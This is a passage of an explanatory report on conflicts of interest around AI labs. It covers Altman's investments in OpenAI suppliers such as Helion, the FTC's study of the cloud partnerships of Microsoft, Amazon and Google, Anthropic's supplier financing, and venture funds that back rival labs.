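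No court has decided whether Hoffman's double role was legal. Even if somebody had brought a claim in time, it might well have failed on the exceptions for small competing sales. Microsoft's revenue was just under $200 billion in its 2022 financial year, and 2 percent of that is about $4 billion. It seems doubtful that Microsoft was selling that much in competition with OpenAI while Hoffman sat on both boards. Inflection, which was a year old when he left OpenAI, would have had trouble reaching even the $4.9 million threshold. The exceptions measure competition by sales, but AI labs compete for researchers, chips and ideas for years before they sell much.

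### Altman's companies as suppliers to OpenAI

Zilis and Hoffman were outsiders, or partly so, who sat on OpenAI's board. Altman's own investments give outside companies a connection to the lab because its leader has a financial stake in them.

Altman has stakes in hundreds of startups. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in 2024 that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion. Yet he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary there was $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Dina's *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026) reports that he was still explaining his lack of equity to Vanity Fair in October 2026.

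Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI makes a conflict with his other companies worse, though it is in some ways a safeguard, since he gains nothing directly from pushing up OpenAI's price. If OpenAI overpays a supplier he has invested in, he collects his share of the supplier's gain and bears none of OpenAI's loss. A founder who owned a fifth of OpenAI would bear a fifth of that loss.

Helion, a Washington state company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, is the best-documented case. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021, three-quarters of that year's funding round. At the trial he confirmed that he owned about a third of the company, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire. Helion has not yet sold any electricity, and nobody has shown that fusion power can be profitable.

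OpenAI's board considered a large power deal with Helion while Zilis was a director. Altman and Brockman both disclosed a financial interest and did not vote. Zilis testified that the proposal was "super out of left field" compared with the other deals that came to the board, and she complained that the discussion lacked substance. OpenAI signed an agreement with Helion in 2024, which Altman described as an opportunity to buy power later. He said OpenAI had never bought or received any.

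A larger proposal became public in April 2026, when Berber Jin and Kate Clark reported in the Wall Street Journal that Altman had asked OpenAI to invest about $500 million in Helion. Helion had fallen behind on its promises and was running short of cash. The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing the Journal's figures in a letter to Altman on 8 May, said the deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman's one-third stake would have been worth over $11 billion at that price, so the deal would have added something like $10 billion to its paper value. Some employees stayed out of the Slack channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

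OpenAI turned down the investment. But it took the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors, and Helion used that agreement to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a newsletter summary of the Journal's report. Brockman testified that the deal was a "non-binding" plan for future agreements. If so, OpenAI gave up very little. The deal could still be worth a great deal to Helion's shareholders, because it lets a startup with no sales show investors that the world's best-known AI company might become its customer.

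In June 2026 Thrive Capital, an investor in OpenAI, put money into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which put Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more. Both figures come from Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article openly hostile to Altman. Thrive was not a disinterested buyer, but it paid less than half the price Altman had wanted OpenAI to pay.

There is an innocent explanation for much of this. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of power, and Altman backed fusion long before OpenAI had any use for it. Microsoft, which Altman does not run, has agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first plant from 2028. A chief executive without a conflict of interest might also have signed OpenAI's power agreement. The $500 million proposal is harder to defend, because OpenAI secured the right to buy electricity without buying shares.

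Altman's other companies also had dealings with OpenAI. He helped negotiate a $200 million deal for OpenAI to use data from Reddit while he owned a large stake in it. He also approached Stoke Space, a rocket company that his family office had invested in, about working with OpenAI on data centres in orbit. The Journal returned to the subject in June and, according to Wallstreetcn, found at least ten companies with large Altman holdings that had done deals with OpenAI or were discussing them. One was the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman's stake had risen more than sixfold in half a year, helped by a large OpenAI order. The order does not prove favouritism, because OpenAI had its own reasons to want a supplier besides Nvidia.

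OpenAI's directors had worried about Altman's investments before. When they dismissed him in November 2023, they knew little about what he owned or whether it posed conflicts of interest. The House committee presented this as a reason for the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, gave broader grounds in her testimony, including a lack of "honesty and candor" and resistance to the board's oversight.

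After Altman's return, a new board set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers, including him. OpenAI did not publish details of how the audit committee works. The House committee asked for a briefing and every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015 by 22 May. A group of Republican state attorneys general also asked the SEC to look into the matter.

Altman testified at the trial that he had consistently recused himself on Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that had involved in practice, Altman said he had stayed out of the decision to go ahead and had not approved the final terms. He also agreed that he had spent a "huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power while chairing Helion's board. He left that board in March 2026, the same month as a second agreement between the companies, whose details he said he did not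 know. Helion told GeekWire that he had stepped down so that the two companies could explore partnerships.

### What disclosure and recusal would have caught

Companies usually handle conflicts of interest by having directors declare their outside interests and stay out of decisions that affect those interests, but these rules would have caught few conflicts at OpenAI.

Zilis's jobs with Musk were no secret, so declaring them would have changed nothing. A disclosure form covering close personal ties to a former director or a likely competitor would have revealed the twins in 2021 instead of July 2022. A form covering only ties to companies doing business with OpenAI might have missed them, because Musk was not selling it anything. To comply with the broader form, she would have had to break her promise to Musk, resign or answer falsely. Recusal would not have helped, since the danger was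 that she might repeat what she heard, and a director who sits out a vote has usually read the papers already. The board could have sent her fewer papers, or required directors to report immediately any rival they heard was being formed. By OpenAI's account of events, the reporting rule would have forced her out before March 2023.

Hoffman had already disclosed his outside ties. He could sit out every vote on Microsoft, but as a co-founder of Inflection he would have had to sit out nearly every discussion. Almost anything said about OpenAI's next model or its prices was useful to a competitor, so his only real remedy was to leave one of the companies.

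In Altman's case the rules appear to have worked as written, at least on the first Helion agreement. He told the board about his interest and did not vote, and other people approved the terms. But he recused himself only at the end of the process, so he could still suggest the deal, and the staff who assessed it knew whose company it was. He did not recuse himself from the Reddit deal. He testified that the talks grew out of a legal dispute and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. That may have been sensible, but it means the board set recusal aside when it was inconvenient.

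OpenAI could adopt stricter rules, such as barring its chief executive from proposing deals with companies he owns, getting an outside valuation and at least one competing offer, or requiring him to sell his stakes. A forced sale might drive out a chief executive whom OpenAI fought hard to get back in 2023. An independent price check would cost almost nothing and would have been most useful for the $35 billion valuation. OpenAI refused that investment, so either its procedure or its staff's unease had some effect.

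Outsiders can do little to enforce any of this. Musk and Zilis asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from doing business with companies in which the defendants had a material financial interest. They relied on a California law against self-dealing in nonprofits, which lets the state attorney general sue, along with the nonprofit itself, its members, its current directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge rejected the request because neither was still involved in OpenAI. Zilis could have sued as a director while she was on the board, when she had doubts about Helion. Enforcement therefore falls mostly to colleagues, but Altman's most senior colleague, Brockman, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee.

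A stock market listing would help more, because SEC rules generally make a listed company report every year, by name, any transaction above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. OpenAI would have to publish its first list in its registration papers, at least 15 days before it began presenting the shares to investors. Altman has put the listing off to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

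## What the cloud companies got with their money: Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Sam Altman partly owned companies that wanted to sell things to OpenAI. On a much larger scale, Microsoft, Amazon and Google own stakes in leading labs and sell them computing power through their cloud businesses, which rent out computers in large data centres. All three also build their own AI models. Each is a supplier, customer and competitor of the lab it backs. An investor with any of these roles is called a strategic investor.

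According to press reports and company announcements, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The investments came with contracts but no vote on either lab's board. Much of what the public knows about the contracts' terms comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission.

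### How the FTC got to read the contracts

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it demand documents and written answers from companies even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

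The FTC required the companies to hand over their agreements, including side letters, and explain why they had made them. The companies also had to show how far each side could influence the other's product launches, prices and hiring, and list the dates and subjects of their regular meetings. The FTC also asked for everything prepared for senior managers since January 2022 about exclusivity and privileged access. It had the answers by September 2024 and published its study on 17 January 2025.

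The internal documents are the most useful evidence, because managers wrote them for one another, not for a regulator. But the FTC has to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so the staff combined or anonymised their findings and blacked out names and figures. A typical finding is that "at least one" partnership contains a certain right, so readers can't reconstruct any single deal. For example, the cloud company that got advance notice of a lab's decisions may or may not be the one that saw its partner's weekly revenue. The staff did not collect evidence from other companies in the market, and they took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

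### Advice, advance notice and a seat for an observer

At least one partnership lets the cloud company's senior executives consult with the lab or advise it. Google probably has such a right, since the British merger authority found one in Google's dealings with Anthropic. At least one partnership also entitles the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. This doesn't let the company veto a decision, but it gives the company time to argue against it or prepare its own products. The FTC staff wrote that the partners had used these rights to varying extents, but gave no example of a lab changing a decision as a result.

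In November 2023, Microsoft discovered how little its rights at OpenAI covered. Although it had invested more in the company than any other outsider, it learned only minutes before everyone else that the board was dismissing Altman. When Altman returned at the end of the month, OpenAI gave Microsoft the observer's seat that Deannah Templeton filled. An observer would probably have noticed that the directors were unhappy with their chief executive, but the board could still have asked the observer to leave the room while it discussed dismissing him.

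Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after about eight months. It told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Press reports said it left because competition authorities were looking into the partnership. Both explanations could be true. The position the FTC and the Justice Department later took on observers in Musk's lawsuit suggests Microsoft's lawyers had some reason to be nervous.

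The FTC study cites a company spokesperson who said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI after giving up the seat. OpenAI would also hold regular stakeholder meetings to "share progress on our mission" and to work together on safety and security. Nobody has published a list of what Microsoft receives. Microsoft already had a close commercial and technical relationship with OpenAI, so it probably lost mainly the chance to hear directors debate.

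### Equal access to new models

A cloud company that has invested in a lab wants its customers to get the lab's newest model on the day it comes out. One of the three wrote that its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers. It also wanted equal treatment on features, support, regional availability and price, and comparable commissions for salespeople. It wanted the lab to promote the cloud version of its models as well as the lab's own version.

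At least one lab effectively agreed to the central demand. It could not release a model through its own API (the paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model) before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model on the API to win customers. This gave the cloud company influence over ordinary business decisions about when and where the lab sold its models, though not over what it built, without requiring meetings between them.

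### Exclusivity and guaranteed spending

OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and confirmed this in January 2023. Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI and described it in 2020 as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed. Switching to another provider would have breached the contract and been slow. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving its work onto Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the deal.

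Anthropic depended less on a single supplier. It took money from both Amazon and Google, and by May 2026 customers could get its models on all three of the largest clouds, according to a funding announcement posted by the Singaporean state fund GIC (2026). But Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner. FTC staff also found that more than one partnership limited the lab's freedom to share benefits with other cloud companies, so at least one of Anthropic's two early contracts must have done so.

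All three partnerships required the lab to spend heavily on its investor's cloud. In a September 2023 contract, Anthropic reportedly committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. It also promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. OpenAI promised to spend billions with Microsoft, but press reports gave no more precise figure.

When a lab spends a cloud company's investment on that company's own computers, which FTC staff called "circular spending", the stake costs the company less than it appears to. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on computing that costs the company $3 billion to provide, the company has paid $3 billion for shares that would cost anyone else $4 billion. It has also gained a large customer. One of the cloud companies considered even this spending fairly safe, because it could rent the machines to others or use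 them itself if the lab failed.

The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked. One company's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment. One of the three has said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, which may also be true.

The labs gained a lot too. They needed more computing power than almost anyone else could supply, and some of their discounts were much bigger than those the cloud companies advertised, though the staff did not compare them with the private discounts that other large customers negotiate. The labs also got engineering support and access to business customers who already used the cloud.

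A startup that wanted to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic had to rent its computers from companies that owned part of those labs, and the partnerships may have made chips harder for other AI companies to get. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. In a separate internal document, one of the three complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. The study does not establish that the partnerships caused the shortage, and demand was rising fast everywhere.

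### What the cloud companies could learn

At least one of the cloud companies saw its partner's revenue trends every week, along with customer updates and the number of customers using the lab's own API. By comparison, an ordinary investor with information rights might see a lab's accounts every quarter. In at least one partnership, the contract required the companies to exchange financial and performance information. One of the five companies described the labs' financial information as "very sensitive".

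Information about the labs' future needs may have been worth even more. An internal document at one cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Data centres and chips take years to design and build, so a company that knows how much memory, electricity and networking the next few generations of models will need can start before its competitors. The same document predicted that the partnership would help the company's chips and data centres win against a competitor, whose name the FTC staff blacked out.

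The labs also helped design chips. Anthropic has publicly described its work with Amazon on future versions of Trainium, Amazon's chip for training models. At least one cloud company also invested to keep a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

Some of the information the cloud companies got was about how to build a frontier model. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, and in some cases the right to test it or sell products based on it. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs, such as text, and planned to train its own models on them.

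A few days after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". He was claiming far more than a shareholder's right to a share of the profits, though he was trying to reassure customers during a crisis and may have made carrying on without OpenAI sound easier than it would have been.

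At least one partnership also included a staff exchange, in which employees of one company could join a team at the other, build products with it and spend most of their working time there. One of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. This is plausible, because a colleague can explain which obvious ideas failed, which a manual on training a model may leave out. The study does not give the number of people who took part or the companies they came from.

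It is less clear what the cloud companies did with all this. One company wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and another document mentioned the danger of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. These passages show that people inside the companies saw the conflict, but not that any particular rival product resulted. A cloud company could keep its investment staff and model builders apart. In a blog post about the study, the FTC staff listed how information moves between those teams as a question for future work.

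### Dissents, replies and closed inquiries

The five commissioners voted unanimously to publish the study, but they disagreed about how much it proved. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the press release that such partnerships can create lock-in, deprive startups of what they need and reveal sensitive information. Andrew Ferguson, who succeeded her days later, objected to the study's fifth section, which covers possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he wrote that readers should skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions.

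Ferguson was right that most of the fifth section is about what could or might happen, and the staff wrote that they had not analysed the effect on competition. His objection does not apply to the fourth section, which describes the contracts, and he thought that publishing it gave the public valuable information. The other Republican commissioner, Holyoak (2025), joined his dissent but went further on this point. She wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the study "leaves no doubt about the significant roles" the three cloud companies play in shaping AI products and markets. She wanted a future study to examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

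Outside critics were harsher. *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, from the Lexington Institute, a think tank near Washington, dismissed the study as a "nothing-burger" with no disturbing findings. That is fair if the test is evidence of illegal conduct, but strange given that the documents show a company planning to train its models on the output of the lab it has invested in.

When the FTC opened the study, Microsoft said that partnerships between independent companies such as itself and OpenAI promoted competition and sped up innovation. Google said it hoped the study would expose cloud companies that lock in their customers, a remark plainly aimed at Microsoft. Microsoft's argument has some force, since OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious competitors to Google without a cloud company's money and computing power.

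Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships and did not open a full merger investigation into any of them. It can act only if an investor has gained at least "material influence" over a company of a certain size. In September 2024 it dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

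The Microsoft case, which ended in March 2025, was much closer. The authority thought that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained actual control, so there was no new merger to investigate. An official added that the decision was not a clean bill of health.

### Microsoft after OpenAI's reorganisation

Microsoft's original deal gave it a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. The reorganisation of October 2025 replaced that with a stake of about 27 percent. According to the companies' joint announcement, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people).

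Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and in return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That commitment makes up most of Microsoft's total in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), a tally of the industry's computing contracts.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their partnership again in 2026. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described an agreement that left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft had also lost its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. This exclusivity had looked like Microsoft's most valuable right, and it ended about seven years after the company first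 invested in OpenAI. By the end of July, Amazon had finished investing $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

Microsoft has gained a large and lucrative customer in OpenAI. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's own revenue, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That is well over what it had invested in OpenAI up to 2024, though Microsoft does not disclose how much of the revenue was profit. In the following quarter, OpenAI brought in $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

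OpenAI also has some leverage over Microsoft. By Prior's account, it owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills at the end of June. Microsoft depends on OpenAI for a ninth of its revenue, so it has to be careful about pressing OpenAI too hard, especially now that OpenAI can take new business to Amazon.

### Anthropic's suppliers as lenders and shareholders

Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 revealed much more about its side of these arrangements. The sums had grown enormously since the FTC collected its evidence. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed, according to an amended version of the filing, to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers, but payments start only as the suppliers deliver them.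 AIStockWire found that Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also drop certain parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver them.

Amazon's accounts listed $18 billion invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon, which runs to April 2036, is about six times that. In 2023 the promised spending roughly matched the investment, so Anthropic could in principle have paid Amazon with the money Amazon invested. Now most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

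Amazon and Google have also made part of their investment conditional. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter citing CNBC. Google promised up to $40 billion, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. The exhibits Rijo reviewed show that Google's conditions are revenue targets and Amazon's involve units of computing capacity.

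Milestones can give an investor influence even if it has no votes. A lab that will receive $30 billion for reaching a revenue target has a strong reason to reach it, perhaps by releasing a model sooner or by putting more staff on sales and fewer on research. The strength of that reason depends on the target, which Anthropic blacked out. If the company expected to pass it easily, the condition may have changed nothing. Anthropic also needs the money less since its share sale in November, which raised more than twice as much as Google promised in total.

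Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, extends credit to Anthropic without lending it cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can cover those fees with up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The interest rate is 9 percent a year, or 13 percent on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter.

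If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9 percent interest and about $1.9 billion at 13 percent. The higher rate gives Anthropic a good reason to stick to the contract. But Broadcom could have tens of billions of dollars at stake that it can recover only if Anthropic prospers, so it has good reason to be flexible if something goes wrong.

Broadcom has also taken on Anthropic's risk by guaranteeing debt. A company set up for the purpose has bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the same newsletter, describes each party's role. Google sells the chips, which Broadcom designs, and owns part of Anthropic. The investment firm Apollo organised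 the company, takes the first losses if the deal goes bad, and has also bought some of the company's safer debt.

These arrangements let Anthropic use far more chips than it could have bought outright. But if its revenue fell short, several of its suppliers would lose money as lenders, guarantors or shareholders while also losing a customer. An ordinary shareholder could sell, but Google and Broadcom would probably have to renegotiate with Anthropic, and they would have much more power in those talks than their shares alone could give them.

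The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. EconoTimes reported that sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. FTC staff had pointed out that a cloud company can see which models its customers use and how much they use them, including models from labs it has no stake in. The cloud companies can therefore see the customer usage behind nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

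Even a stock market filing gives an incomplete account of these partnerships. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the amended prospectus with what Anthropic's partners had told the SEC in 2026 and counted eighteen relationships. Each side named the other in only four, and neither of Google's two relationships was among them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

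When the FTC studied these investments, each cloud company had invested in either OpenAI or Anthropic, but not both. Amazon now owns part of both. Microsoft, still one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If either cloud company still has rights similar to those the FTC staff described, it could be receiving confidential information from two direct competitors while building models to compete with both.

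## Venture funds that back rival labs, and what happened in medical devices and drugs

Venture capital funds pool investors' money to buy stakes in young companies. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, they have no models of their own to improve, but a fund that owns part of two rivals could pass one company's plans to the other. Venture capitalists were therefore long expected to back only one of several competing companies.

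The norm exists because startups tell their investors so much. Founders describe their technology and strategy while seeking investment, and rarely get a confidentiality agreement, as Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues pointed out in *Exposed* (2015), a study of medical-device startups. After the fund invests, one of its partners often joins the board and learns much more.

Venture capitalists followed the norm against backing rivals less strictly than they claimed. Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, reported that the share of startups that shared a venture investor with another startup in their industry rose from under 10 percent in 1995 to over 50 percent by 2018. Companies in the same industry are not always direct rivals, but some funds did back direct rivals. Every venture capitalist Pahnke and colleagues interviewed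 said that other firms did this but denied that their own did.

### Why Sequoia walked away from Finix

Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture firms, gave up $21 million in 2020 to keep to the norm against backing rivals. On 4 February, the payments company Finix announced a $35 million round led by Sequoia. Soon afterwards, Sequoia told Finix that the deal conflicted with its older investment in Stripe, a much larger payments company. Finix announced that Sequoia had returned its shares, board seat and information rights, and had let Finix keep the $21 million. Finix then used some of the returned shares to raise another $10 million.

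Sequoia had checked for a conflict before it invested. According to Axios' *Behind Sequoia's stumble* (2020), it asked payments specialists, who said the two companies' products and business models were quite different. It did not ask the ordinary merchants and software companies choosing between them. Stripe apparently never asked Sequoia to leave. Pat Grady, the partner who led the deal, said the firm wanted "to honor our commitments".

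Giving up the Finix investment may also have been good business for Sequoia. Stripe became one of the most valuable companies in its portfolio, and $21 million was a modest amount to pay to show future founders that the firm would protect them. Sequoia's partners still had the information they had learned about Finix before the firm gave up its right to receive more.

### The five companies on OpenAI's list

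In 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital and Tiger Global. Reuters journalists Tong, Cai and Hu, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI wanted the investors not to invest in five other companies. Three were developing large language models: Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, the new company of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other two were the search startup Perplexity and Glean, which makes search tools for businesses. OpenAI was evidently worried about AI application companies as well as rival labs.

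An unofficial copy of evidence from Musk's lawsuit, techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), includes an undated message in which Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. He added that "only a select few companies ever get to do that". If the copy is accurate, the message probably dates from before March 2023, because it discusses whether Reid Hoffman was a good director after co-founding Inflection.

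Musk claimed in the lawsuit that OpenAI was barring its investors from funding xAI. Altman denied this in a sworn declaration, as Foretek (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*. He said investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in its competitors. He called this an "industry standard" protection, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic’s proposed $25B megaround* (2026).

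A ban would force a fund that wanted to buy Anthropic shares to stay out of OpenAI or break its contract. The rule Altman described would let the fund own and profit from both, but OpenAI would stop sending it confidential accounts and plans. That matters little to a fund that simply wants to hold the shares, but more to one that relies on the accounts to decide whether to invest again. The rule also applies only to "non-passive" investments, so a fund that bought a rival's shares without a board seat or information rights could presumably argue that it was passive and keep its access to OpenAI.

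A ban also harms competitors more than cutting off information does. If OpenAI could stop enough large funds from backing rivals, a new lab might struggle to raise money however good its research was. Cutting off information protects OpenAI's secrets while leaving those funds free to invest in rivals.

Reuters' report and Altman's declaration could both be true. OpenAI may have asked investors for a promise in conversation and put only the weaker rule in its contracts. An investor hoping to join the next funding round might well respect the request even if no court would enforce it.

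### Sequoia and Altimeter on both sides

Sequoia had owned part of OpenAI since 2021. In 2024 it also joined a $6 billion round for xAI, which The Information described as part of a trend among venture firms and compared to buying an index fund. Sequoia had personal reasons to back both labs, having invested in several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX and Neuralink, and early on in Altman's first startup, Loopt. SiliconANGLE reported that Altman later scouted for deals for Sequoia and helped introduce it to Stripe, the company for which Sequoia gave up Finix.

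In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sequoia was about to invest in Anthropic as well. The next month Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) named Sequoia and Altimeter Capital among the firms expected to join Anthropic's planned round of more than $20 billion. Altimeter had described OpenAI as its biggest bet ever.

A person familiar with Sequoia's thinking told the Financial Times that Anthropic was so big that the deal had "gone from a VC investment to a stock investment". The firm also expected the labs to develop different strengths, so that more than one could win. eWeek's *Sequoia Joins Mega AI Investment in Anthropic* (2026) linked the decision to a change of leadership. Roelof Botha, who had been wary of investing heavily in a few AI companies, had lost his post as head of Sequoia in November. One of his two successors was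 Pat Grady, who had explained the firm's exit from Finix six years earlier.

The comparison with stocks works if the fund sees only what a stock market investor would see. People don't usually worry when a pension fund owns shares in both Ford and General Motors, because it learns about them from published accounts. In early 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed, and an investor in either could still negotiate for private information. Sequoia has not said whether it was receiving such information from OpenAI, or whether OpenAI stopped sharing it.

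The expectation that the labs will diverge is less convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models to businesses and programmers. When Sequoia invested in Finix, it also misjudged how customers would see two products.

Another, simpler reason may be that few investors can provide the sums labs now need, so a lab that insisted on exclusivity would cut itself off from much of the available money. Anthropic and SpaceX have since gone public, which reduces the problem because investors' private information rights normally end when a company lists. OpenAI can still readily give favoured shareholders private information about its finances.

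### Promises to keep secrets apart

A fund that invests in two rivals can promise to build an information wall. It puts different partners in charge of the two companies, restricts who can open each company's files, and forbids the two teams to discuss the companies with each other. If everyone follows these rules, neither company's plans will reach the other through the fund. Banks have long used such walls between staff who advise companies and staff who trade shares. A venture firm will usually find it harder, because a handful of partners tend to decide on investments together and share in the profits from all of them.

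A company that suspects a leak has trouble proving it. Alarm.com, a home-security business, sued the investment firm ABS Capital Partners, which had held a seat on Alarm.com's board and later invested in a competitor. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2018, because showing that an investor had access to secrets and then invested in a rival was not enough to show misuse. Eldar and Grennan (2023), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, nevertheless cite this as a case of an investor using one company's secrets to help another.

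A director normally may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company and give it to another company. Many American startups waive that rule for their investors, and the National Venture Capital Association's model documents include such a waiver. Eldar and Grennan surveyed 25 lawyers who work on venture deals, and three-quarters of them said the waiver was a standard term.

The main studies of shared investors measured what happened to startups whose investors also backed others in the same field, whatever precautions the funds took. None of them compared funds with information walls to funds without them, so they cannot show whether the walls work.

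### Fewer new devices from surgical startups

Pahnke and colleagues studied all 147 venture-backed American startups founded between 1986 and 2007 to make devices for minimally invasive surgery, which is done through small cuts. For each year, they counted the devices each company got approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose approval is required to sell a device in the United States. They treated two companies as competitors if both worked mainly in the same field, such as cardiology or urology. Two competitors had a tie if the same fund had invested in both within the previous three years.

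A company with one such tie had 30 percent fewer device approvals a year than a similar company with none. The average company had about one approval every two years, so the loss is roughly one approval every six years.

The 30 percent figure depends a good deal on the formula. The researchers added 0.01 to the number of ties and took the logarithm, which gave a coefficient of −0.076. Going from no ties to one multiplies expected approvals by (1.01/0.01)^−0.076, or about 0.70, and going from one tie to ten multiplies them by about 0.84. Under this formula, most of the harm comes from the first tie. When the researchers used the plain count instead, they found no significant effect. They preferred the logarithm because it fitted the data better, which is a fair reason, but the exact size of the loss is less certain than its direction.

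The drop in approvals was largest when the fund had reason to favour the competitor. If the shared fund had invested in more of the competitor's rounds than the company's, a first tie was associated with 55 percent fewer approvals. If it had invested in more of the company's rounds, the drop disappeared. A company that was always farther from the fund's offices than its competitor had 56 percent fewer approvals, while one that was always nearer had 21 percent more.

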